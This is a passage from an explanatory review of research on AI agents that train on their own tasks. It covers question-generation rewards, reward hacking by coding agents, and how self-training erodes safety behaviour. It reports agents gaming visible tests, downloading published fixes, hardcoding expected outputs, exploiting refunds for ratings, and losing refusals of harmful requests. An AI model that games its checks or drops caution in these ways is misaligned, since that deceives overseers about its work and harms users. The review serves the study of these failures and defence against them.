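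The last row shows a different weakness. The solver often fails all five attempts at a genuine four-hop question, which then earns no difficulty reward, so a proposer asked for four hops can do better by writing an obscure question about one passage. Dr. Zero's prompt tells the proposer to make exactly $n-1$ searches for an $n$-hop question, but the format reward doesn't count searches. Comparing questions within hop groups doesn't help either, because each question is grouped by the number of hops the program requested, even if it needs fewer.

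### What the proposer wrote when asked for several hops

Yue and colleagues counted the hops in questions from two rival methods, but for Dr. Zero itself they relied on the generation schedule, under which 60% of prompts ask for two to four hops. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checked the questions that those prompts produce. It reproduced Dr. Zero with two models, and each version wrote 33,923 questions for training its solver. The table covers the questions labelled multi-hop, about 20,000 per model. The seed passage is the document that the program gives the proposer to start from.

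| Hop label | Qwen2.5-3B, no search | Qwen2.5-3B, answer in seed passage | Qwen3-4B, no search | Qwen3-4B, answer in seed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 79.34% | 83.1% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 96.3% | 90.21% | 85.4% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 90.05% | 83.1% |
| All multi-hop | 99.995% | 96.4% | 84.73% | 83.9% |

For the smaller model, 99.995% means that the proposer used the search engine for just one of 20,201 questions. One question labelled four-hop asks on which beach an Australian battalion first landed during the Allied invasion of Lae, and the seed passage states that it came ashore on Red Beach. Another, labelled three-hop, asks "What is the fundamental group of a topological group G?" and has the reference answer "Abelian". This answer is also in the seed passage, but it names a property of the fundamental group without identifying the group.

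The last column for each model may overstate the problem, because an answer can appear in a passage by coincidence. A second test suggests that any overstatement is small. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 of Dr. Zero's two- and three-hop questions with only the seed passage, and it produced the reference answer for 81 of them.

These questions can still be difficult for the solver, which doesn't see the seed passage and has to find it among millions of others. The solver gets practice finding one obscure passage but little practice combining several. The audit's findings are a good explanation for why Dr. Zero scores well on one-hop tests and poorly on multi-hop tests.

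The reward may not have caused the behavior. Qian and colleagues counted searches only after training, so the 3-billion-parameter model may already have been ignoring the instruction to search before then. Yue and colleagues also published examples in which their proposer does search, and a reproduction may differ from the original. Even so, the reward did not correct the problem, and the hop labels described the data inaccurately.

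### Rewarding evidence instead of difficulty

Dr. Free changes both the material that the proposer works from and the reward it receives.

#### Questions from a knowledge graph

The material comes from Wikidata5M, a knowledge graph with about 20.6 million facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, such as a film and its director. A program follows random links between entities to make a chain of one to three links. One chain runs from the Abruka rear lighthouse to the island of Abruka, and then to Estonia.

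The program discards chains that return to an earlier entity or contain an ambiguous name. It allows only about 40 types of relation, chosen because they usually lead to a single answer. It also tests whether a solver could follow the chain. The starting entity's Wikipedia article must mention the next entity, and a search for each entity along the way must find the article about the one after it. About 100,000 chains passed these tests.

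The proposer receives a chain and a passage about each entity in it. It writes a question that names only the starting entity and uses the last entity as the reference answer. In the lighthouse example, it asked which country contains the island where the lighthouse stands. Because the proposer no longer runs searches, it can't skip them.

#### A reward based on likelihood

A proposer could still write a bad question from a good chain. The reward therefore measures whether the answer becomes more predictable when a model reads all the evidence than when it takes any of several shortcuts. A frozen scoring model reads the question $q$ and a context $c$. The program then measures how probable the model finds the $T$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ of the reference answer:

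$$\ell(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}, q, c).$$

For a multi-hop question, the gain is

$$g = \ell(c_{\text{all}}) - \max_{b \in B}\, \ell(b),$$

where $c_{\text{all}}$ contains every passage on the chain. The set $B$ of shortcut contexts contains no evidence at all, the seed passage alone, the results of a single search that uses the question as its query, and each later passage on its own. A one-hop question needs only one passage, so its gain compares the likelihood after one search with the likelihood from memory.

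The table shows invented values for the lighthouse question. In the middle column, the scoring model needs both the lighthouse and island passages. In the right-hand column, the lighthouse passage happens to mention Estonia.

| Context | Log-likelihood, several passages needed | Log-likelihood, lighthouse passage is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Lighthouse passage | −1.9 | −0.1 |
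| One search with the question | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Island passage | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Estonia passage | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| All passages | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gain | 1.2 | −0.1 |

In the middle column, the best shortcut is the island passage, so the gain is $-0.2 - (-1.4) = 1.2$. The full evidence makes each answer token about 3.3 times as probable as the island passage alone does. In the right-hand column, the gain is negative because the lighthouse passage alone does slightly better than all the passages together.

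The program then converts the gain into a reward that cannot fall below zero or exceed 3:

$$s = 3\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0, g)}{3}\right).$$

A gain of 1.2 becomes 1.14. A well-formed question gets another 0.2, for a total of 1.34, while the question in the right-hand column gets only the 0.2. To earn the larger part of the reward, the proposer must also give the chain's last entity as its answer, and that answer must appear in a passage other than the seed.

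In a real case from the paper, a question leading from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence River would have had a gain of 1.42 if the program had not tested the seed passage on its own. That test lowered the gain to −0.95, so the question received no reward for its evidence.

The solver doesn't have to attempt any questions during proposer training. On the same hardware, 50 steps of this training took 0.82 hours with Dr. Free and 7.88 hours with Dr. Zero.

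#### Results and what produced them

Qian and colleagues compared the two methods on five models. For the two Qwen2.5 models, they used the Dr. Zero scores that Yue and colleagues reported. The table gives average exact-match scores on the four multi-hop test sets, calculated from the published results for each set, and the change on the three one-hop sets.

| Model | Dr. Zero, multi-hop | Dr. Free, multi-hop | Change, multi-hop | Change, one-hop |
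|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | +9.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 34.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 27.9 | +6.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.5 | 34.2 | +1.7 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.1 | 37.3 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

The multi-hop gains range from 1.7 to 9.5 points, and the audit covered the models with the lowest and highest gains. The model with the highest gain was the one whose proposer almost never searched in the audit, which fits the explanation. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the smaller model's Dr. Zero score comes from the original, not from the reproduction that Qian and colleagues audited. Unlike Dr. Zero, Dr. Free also beat Search-R1, which trained on human questions, on the multi-hop tests at both model sizes compared.

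The results look reliable for the two Qwen2.5 models. Three training runs of the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.1 over all seven test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the lowest run scored above Dr. Zero's 32.6.

When Qian and colleagues kept the graph but restored the difficulty reward, the smallest model scored 26.7 on multi-hop tests. That is about halfway between Dr. Zero and Dr. Free, so the graph and the evidence reward seem to contribute about equally. With both rewards, the model averaged 34.0 over all seven sets, no better than with difficulty alone (34.3) and worse than with evidence alone (37.5). An untrained proposer that wrote questions from the same chains did worst, at 30.6, so good chains are not enough on their own.

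*EVE-Agent* (Arai and Ichikawa, 2026) also rewards evidence. Each generated example must include a passage from the source along with the answer, and the proposer's reward depends partly on how useful that passage is. According to Qian and colleagues, EVE-Agent adds this reward to the difficulty reward.

#### What the graph can't supply

Nobody wrote training questions for Dr. Free, but it still depends on human work because its reference answers are entries in a graph that people built. The choice of relations also determines which questions can be generated. For example, a chain of single relations can't produce a question that compares two rivers or counts a team's titles.

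Some of the permitted relations, such as "award received", "employer" and "position held", can have more than one answer, since many people have had several of each. The program looks for relations with one target or nearly one, but "employer" would pass that test if the database listed only one of a person's employers.

Longer chains were also less useful. Adding four-hop questions lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 37.5 to 34.9. Qian and colleagues suspect that long chains more often produce unclear questions. Some short chains produce them too, such as "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?", whose answer is "Walker family" because the specialist was Charles D. Walker. The passages make that answer more likely, so a likelihood reward would probably not reject the question, even though no user would ask it.

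### Measuring how much searching a question takes

*SearchMaster*, released in August 2026, instead keeps the proposer searching. One model acts as both proposer and solver, with tools to search a fixed collection of about 15 million documents, open them and find text within them. A frozen copy of the original model acts as verifier.

Its developers describe two ways the proposer writes false multi-hop questions. Sometimes it stays close to the seed document and asks about a fact stated there. Other times it visits related documents but leaves the links between them out of the question, so one of those documents is enough to answer it. The proposer uses the search tool in both cases, so counting its searches would not reliably expose either.

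Later in training, the model also opens documents far more often than it needs to. Opening a document often helps early in training, so the reward for correct answers reinforces it. In late traces with at least twice as many opens as searches, 56.3% of the extra opens went to documents the model had already seen.

#### Three controls and a frozen verifier

To address the false questions, the proposer is instructed to build an evidence chain. It has to start from the seed, follow a link to another document, record what it found there and continue. It then writes a question that requires the whole chain to answer.

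Four filters check the candidate before the solver sees the question. They reject it if the proposer barely used its tools, if a part is missing, if the verifier finds the answer unsupported or the chain illogical, or if the verifier can answer the question without tools. The solver then makes eight attempts, and the verifier compares each answer with the reference answer.

Questions that all eight attempts or none of them answer correctly earn 0.2. For the rest, the reward depends on search depth, which is the number of different search queries in an attempt. If $h_{\min}$ is the smallest depth among the successful attempts, the proposer earns

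$$r = 0.2 + 0.8\,\min\!\left(\frac{h_{\min}}{10},\, 1\right).$$

If three attempts succeed after 3, 7 and 9 queries, $h_{\min}$ is 3 and the reward is 0.44. The reward uses the minimum rather than the average, which is over 6, because one short success shows that the question can be answered with only three queries.

The third control is a penalty for opening too many documents, which applies to both roles:

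$$\text{penalty} = 0.5 \times \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{n_{\text{open}}}{n_{\text{search}}} - 1.5,\; 0,\; 1\right),$$

where clip limits the value to between 0 and 1. A trace with 20 opens and 10 searches has a ratio of 2 and loses 0.25.

The verifier stays frozen, so training can't make it more likely to accept the model's questions or better at catching errors. Search depth doesn't measure whether a reference answer is right, so a question with a wrong answer could earn the full reward if a single attempt matched that answer after ten searches. The verifier, a 9-billion-parameter model, is meant to catch such errors by reading the proposer's evidence.

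#### How much the controls added

Over 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy on six search benchmarks rose from 38.19% to 51.52%. The accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter version rose from 51.25% to 62.54%. Both models improved on all five benchmarks that use the live web, although they were trained entirely offline. GPT-5 graded these tests against known answers, so the gains don't depend on the verifier's scores.

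The developers tested the controls on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard questions and a fixed document collection. The baseline in the second row used the same filters, but its difficulty reward peaked when half the attempts succeeded.

| Training of the 9-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.12% |
| Self-play with a pass-rate reward | 45.18% |
| Evidence chains added | 53.25% |
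| Search-depth reward added | 52.89% |
| Evidence chains and search-depth reward | 57.71% |
| All three controls | 60.24% |

Half of the 30-point gain came from ordinary self-play, so a flawed pass-rate reward can still help a lot, at least with four filters applied before it. The evidence chains and the search-depth reward account for most of the other half. The opening penalty added 2.5 points, or 21 questions, which could partly be chance because there was only one training run.

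Under the pass-rate reward, $h_{\min}$ rose at first, then settled at 2 or 3 as the solver improved. Under the depth reward, it stayed between 8 and 10.

To check the questions, the developers had GLM-5, another company's model, classify 10,000 tasks from each of three settings. GLM-5 marked a task invalid if the task gave away its answer or lacked support in the documents.

| Proposer | True multi-hop | False multi-hop | Invalid |
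|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Untrained, evidence-chain prompt | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained with all controls | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

Even the untrained proposer wrote mostly false or invalid tasks, so this failure can occur without a reward. The table doesn't include a proposer trained with the pass-rate reward, so we can't tell from it whether that reward makes the tasks worse.

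SearchMaster's method takes far more computation than Dr. Free's, but it needs no knowledge graph. For each seed document, the proposer writes eight candidates, and the solver may attempt each one eight times, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt.

### Coding agents and the tests they can see

For coding tasks, running the program is a better check than a solver's pass rate. But a test suite covers only part of what a user wants, and an agent that works against the same tests for long enough can raise its score without improving the program.

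*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team works at Weco AI and is not the Zhao team behind Absolute Zero. Their agents repeatedly edited a program and saw its score, for 100 steps. The models' parameters never changed, so "self-improving" refers to the program. Each task had a public score, which guided the edits, and a private score closer to real use. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

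In 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one neural network operation. The public score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. Across all configurations, 73.8% of Kernel-Bench attempts and 46.8% of ALE-Bench attempts counted as hacking. The table gives the rates for the standard agent.

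| Model | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

More steps made the problem worse on Kernel-Bench. The gap between the share of tasks with a public improvement and the share with a private improvement grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

Some of the agents' tricks were clearly illegitimate, such as disabling the gradients that training depends on. But the definition also covers legitimate work that didn't help. A kernel can run faster in isolation without speeding up a model's training if other operations take up most of the training time. The percentages therefore overstate how often agents exploited their tests.

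The team also tried having the model review its own history for signs of hacking. On Kernel-Bench, reviewing after a random 15% of steps lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but with reviews after 10% or 20% of steps, the rates were 81.6% and 79.9%. The improvement at 15% may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why it should work when 10% and 20% don't. Reviewing every new public record lowered the rate to 59.1% on Kernel-Bench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

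*SpecBench* (2026), a later and larger study, gave agents 30 systems to build, from a small parser to an operating system. The visible tests covered individual features, and the hidden tests combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with the size of the system, and stronger models had smaller gaps. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the visible tests and their expected outputs instead of a compiler.

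An incomplete test suite can also cause a gap between visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without seeing SpecBench. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. The gap arose mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which its developers' tests had not included.

These agents weren't training on their own traces. When an agent does, the reward makes a successful trick more common. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes this risk in training on software repairs. The agent was given a bug report and a copy of the code and was supposed to fix the bug. In some cases it downloaded the published fix, which passed the tests without showing that the agent could have found the fix itself. In response, the developers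 added alignment examples before reinforcement learning, prepared the environments to prevent such leaks, screened the environments with adversarial tests, and audited traces throughout training.

Reward hacking can fall as optimisation continues. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrote the program directing its own work, with versions selected by a numeric grade. On kernel tasks that had played no part in the selection, the rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for a later version and 32% for a still later one, compared with 39% for an agent that people had designed. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

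### Does a fix remove the exploit or move it?

The best evidence is the GPT-4o audit of 100 questions from each of three methods. GPT-4o tried to answer each question from memory, from the seed passage, from the results of one search and from each passage on its own. The table shows how often it reached the reference answer.

| Shortcut | Dr. Zero | Graph with difficulty reward | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
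| From memory | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| Seed passage only | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| One search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
| Any single passage | 88% | 51% | 5% |

Adding the graph while keeping the difficulty reward partly replaced one exploit with another. Far fewer questions had their answer in the seed passage, but almost three times as many required no evidence at all. A chain of well-known facts often ends in an answer that a large model can guess, such as a country, and the difficulty reward does not penalize such questions.

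Dr. Free's reward nearly eliminated all four shortcuts that the audit measures, but it penalises those same four. A three-hop question that needs only two of its passages would pass both the reward and the audit. A question too garbled to answer could also pass both, because the audit records a shortcut only when GPT-4o gives the reference answer. It would be useful to also measure how often GPT-4o gives that answer when it has all the passages.

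The task writer can also learn to exploit the scoring model. When Qian and colleagues kept the original scoring model for a second round, the solver earned more reward in training, but its score on held-out questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. They suggest that the task writer had learned to write questions that suited that scoring model but were too easy for the solver. When they instead replaced the scoring model with the latest solver, the held-out score barely changed over the round, from 0.378 to 0.373. This single experiment suggests that even a good scoring model needs regular updating.

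SearchMaster's controls can be gamed in a different way, by adding pointless searches. An agent with 20 opens and 10 searches can avoid the whole penalty by adding four such searches, which bring the ratio of opens to searches below 1.5. If those searches use new wording, they also increase the search depth for which the proposer is rewarded, and the same model plays both roles. A depth of 8 to 10 is therefore not enough to show that the searches were necessary. The higher scores on outside benchmarks suggest that many were. A direct test would be to delete searches from successful traces and check whether the remaining evidence still supports the answer.

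In coding tasks, hiding some of the tests lets developers see how much an agent is exploiting the visible ones, but doesn't stop it from doing so. Removing published fixes from the environment prevents the agent from copying them, at least until it finds another source. Developers can also add the hidden tests to the reward, but they then need new hidden tests, because the agent will start to optimise for the old ones.

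## What happens to an agent's safety training in these loops?

The rewards and filters described so far mostly measure whether an agent completed its task. Developers also train models to behave safely, for example by refusing harmful requests or asking before doing something irreversible. A self-training loop can weaken this behaviour even without an attack or harmful traces in the data.

### How caution drops out of the data

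Suppose a user whose disk is nearly full asks an agent to free some space. In one attempt, the agent deletes the largest folder, and in another, it lists files and asks which the user still needs. A filter that only checks for free space keeps the first attempt and discards the second. The WebArena filter would have discarded many refusals too, because it rejected answers that began with "No". Asking and refusing then become rarer with each round of training, even when they are the right response.

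An agent can also become less cautious when all its training tasks are harmless. Every example then shows an agent carrying out the task, and fine-tuning on those examples changes the same parameters that produce refusals. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks made models more likely to carry out harmful ones and less likely to refuse.

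In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Zhao team from those in earlier sections) found a similar effect without any training. They put lessons from an agent's harmless tasks into its prompt, then gave it harmful browser tasks. GPT-4o carried out 51% of these, up from 37% without the lessons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 22%, up from 17%. When extra instructions of the same length replaced the lessons, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the content of the lessons caused the change, not the longer prompt. Most of the lessons behind the new failures described how to carry out a task but not when to stop.

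### Models trained on their own tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution". They studied four things a self-improving agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task).

For the first, they tested four Absolute Zero models, each trained only on programming tasks it had written itself. The first three score columns show the percentage of harmful requests that received a safe response, and the last shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

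| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every safety score fell after self-training. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so its smallest drop could be due to chance, but scores on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000, fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and one afterwards.

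The two base models had no separate safety training to lose. Some of their early answers may also have counted as safe because they were too poor to be harmful. If so, greater ability alone would lower the safety score. This explains the drop in outright refusals less convincingly.

SEAgent, which operates a computer, provides clearer evidence of lost caution. Before self-training, it refused to add a horrific picture to a video meant to frighten people on social media. After training on tasks generated from its own failures, it complied. Its rate of unsafe completions on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. An instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model also became less safe after training on generated planning tasks.

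Shao and colleagues also tested the simplest form of self-training. They collected every correct solution from the 7-billion-parameter coding model's self-play and fine-tuned the original model on them. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They found nothing harmful in the data and suggested that pressure to perform well on tasks was the main cause. The comparison shows that fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions can weaken its safety more than reinforcement learning does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of performance pressure, because both methods apply it.

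### Changes to memory, tools and workflow

Agents can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any change to their parameters. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. After three rounds of collecting strategies from software repairs in its memory, it refused 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

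In a simulated customer service job, the agent's behaviour was stable, then changed abruptly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It started using refunds to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60.

Rewriting traces as general instructions may increase the risk of unsafe actions. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared harmless traces with skills distilled from them. The skills led to unsafe actions 5.9 to 16.0 percentage points more often than the traces did, depending on the benchmark.

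When Shao and colleagues let a program optimise an agent's workflow for coding, the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and sometimes picked the more detailed one, which for a malicious request could also be the more harmful one.

In the tool tests, agents created and reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases, and the best model rejected only 7.3% of software projects that contained hidden malicious code. These tests had no comparison from before the agents began to change, so the results show unsafe behavior but not whether it became more common.

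*SEABench* (2026) compares a self-evolving agent with an unchanged one. The self-evolving agent had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), while the unchanged agent had 833 in the same number (24%). Self-evolution made a substantial existing problem worse.

### The alignment tipping process

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) tested how quickly rewards can override what a model learned in training. It added an agent's past choices and rewards to the prompt while keeping the model's parameters fixed.

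The agent could solve maths problems with Python, at a cost of 0.7 units, or by reasoning unaided, at a cost of 0.2. Han and colleagues first trained versions of Qwen3-4B to use Python. Each version then worked through up to five easy problems that didn't require Python before attempting a hard one. The table gives percentages on 157 hard problems.

| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy, after five |
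|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

The version trained with GRPO cut its tool use by more than half after three easy problems. Both trained versions started more accurate than the original model and ended less accurate.

However, declining to use Python is hardly a safety failure. The prompt told the agent to maximise its reward and draw at least one lesson from experience, and on easy problems the cheaper method was the right choice. In the published example prompt, a correct answer to an olympiad problem earns 1.2 units. With that reward, Python is worth its extra cost only if it raises the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points. Elsewhere, the paper gives a reward of 5.0 for hard problems, which lowers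 the threshold to 10 points.

In a second test, eight agents decided whether to "collude" after training that discouraged it. Collusion rose over three rounds when success required two or four participants, and fell when it required six or eight. This test has a similar weakness, because the example prompt describes investing in a shared pool that pays everyone if enough people join, which looks more like cooperation than wrongdoing. In a third test, on bargaining, agents trained with DPO mostly kept to their assigned roles for all six rounds.

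These experiments show that a few rewarded examples can outweigh a trained preference. If a developer then fine-tuned the model on the later traces, the new behaviour could become permanent, but Han and colleagues didn't test that step.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards during training led a model to misbehave in other ways too. After later safety training, the model behaved well in some contexts but not in others. Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that the hack is allowed, to keep it from learning that breaking rules is acceptable in general.

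Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested how well such remedies work and found that adding good examples mostly hid the problem from the standard test. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, so they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a coding format, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

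Fine-tuning afterwards on up to 10,000 good conversations had the same limitation. So did inoculation prompting, although it left less misbehaviour when the model trained on its own outputs, as a self-trained agent does. A clean result on standard questions is therefore weak evidence that a remedy worked. These experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they don't show how often an ordinary loop would create the problem.

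### Traits that survive filtering

Removing every visible sign of a trait from the data may not stop a model from learning it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and filtered out everything except numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these sequences became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as they always do when a model trains on its own traces.

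Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. When the system prompt differed from the one used in training, the highest rate was 19.9%, and with full fine-tuning the effect disappeared. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), however, demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks and presents it as a general phenomenon.

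Training on agent traces can also pass on unsafe behaviour, even when the traces have been filtered. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), training on filtered traces increased unsafe behaviour by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and 20.0 in another, though results varied widely between training runs.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 traces that included harmful steps. In one, an agent analysing students' work also slowed down an unrelated program that monitored campus printers. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these traces and measured how often the model leaked confidential information in a staged scenario.

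| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Traces with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same traces with those steps removed | 24.6% |
| Traces written to be harmless | 15.5% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. However, more than half of the increase also appeared with traces that were harmless from the start, so much of it was not caused by harmful intent in the data. The generator and the student were different models, and the leaking test used a single prompt.

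#### What this means for an agent that already has the trait

In subliminal learning experiments, the student starts without the trait, whereas an agent that continues training on its own traces already has whatever trait those traces carry. The experiments suggest that filtering the traces might not remove the trait, but they don't suggest that it will grow stronger.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether traits grow when models are trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Traits usually persisted or faded under ordinary fine-tuning. They grew reliably under continual DPO, but not when each round restarted from the original model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) also reports that a trait decays slowly when it passes through a series of models by subliminal learning.

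Restarting from the original model is common in the systems described earlier. It seems to prevent bad habits from growing over successive rounds, but it also recreates the conditions for subliminal learning. If an agent picks up a bad habit in the second round, its filtered traces could pass that habit to the fresh copy in the third, unless the developer discards those traces.

### Training on safety alongside the task

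A developer can keep a filter from discarding cautious responses by including risky and harmful tasks in every round and rewarding the safe response. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this for a released model, in which safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in one stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3%, but compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. In the next stage, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. If these changes compound, refusals rose by about 3.5% overall and compliance fell by about 1.6%. There is no comparison without the safety tasks, so it isn't possible to tell how much they contributed.

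The same trade-off appeared when Zhao and colleagues added refusals to an agent's memory. The agent carried out fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer harmless ones. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) recommends safeguards both when an agent saves a skill and when it reuses one, because an agent can save an unsafe way of completing a task for later use.

Safety training after the loop also helps. Training with Absolute Zero lowered a 7-billion-parameter base model's HarmBench safety score from 64.0% to 59.5%. Shao and colleagues then used DPO on 1,000 safety examples, which raised the score to 62.75%. They considered this insufficient because it was still below the original score, but the remaining gap is only five requests out of 400.

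The most encouraging result comes from safety training before the agent learns to be more helpful. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks with simulated tools. If $s_S$ is the safety score after safety training, $s_H$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $s_{SH}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, the share of the safety gain that survives is

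$$\frac{s_{SH}-s_H}{s_S-s_H}.$$

On average, 84% of the effect of safety training survived further training. Before Plaut's safety training, the models typically acted at the first opportunity without checking what the user needed, so their developers' safety training may never have covered this kind of caution. Plaut used DPO, which penalised movement away from the safety-trained model, and traces from 27 different models. Safety can last under these conditions, but an agent that imitates its own successes may not retain as much.

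### Retesting after each round

A capability score won't reveal a loss of caution. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends assessing safety separately across successive updates. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) gives a definition that can serve as a test. If $R_t$ is the average probability that the model refuses a fixed set of harmful prompts after round $t$, safety has degraded when

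$$R_t < R_0 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the loss that the developer will tolerate.

The comparison with the original model, $R_0$, is important because small losses add up. If the tolerance is 3 points and the refusal rate drops by 2 points every round, each round passes when the developer compares it only with the previous one, but after five rounds the rate has fallen by 10 points.

The test also needs enough prompts to detect small losses. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on a difference between two independent scores of around 60% is about 7 points, so a loss of 4.5 points could go unnoticed. With 2,000 prompts, the margin is about 3 points. Some of the prompts should resemble the agent's training tasks, given what Dubiński and colleagues found. The test should also include harmless requests to detect excessive refusals.

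Shao and colleagues recommend testing each update before deploying it and keeping a way to undo it, but they didn't measure how much harm this would prevent.

### Small models and staged tests

Much of this evidence comes from small models or artificial situations. The detailed results for self-training come from models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues' main test used one with 4 billion. Commercial developers also do far more safety training than these researchers did.

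Size alone doesn't seem to prevent the problem, since safety also declined in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the 480-billion-parameter coding agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in the last two, only the agent's memory changed. These studies give good reason to test the strongest models for a loss of caution after self-training, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how large that loss would be.
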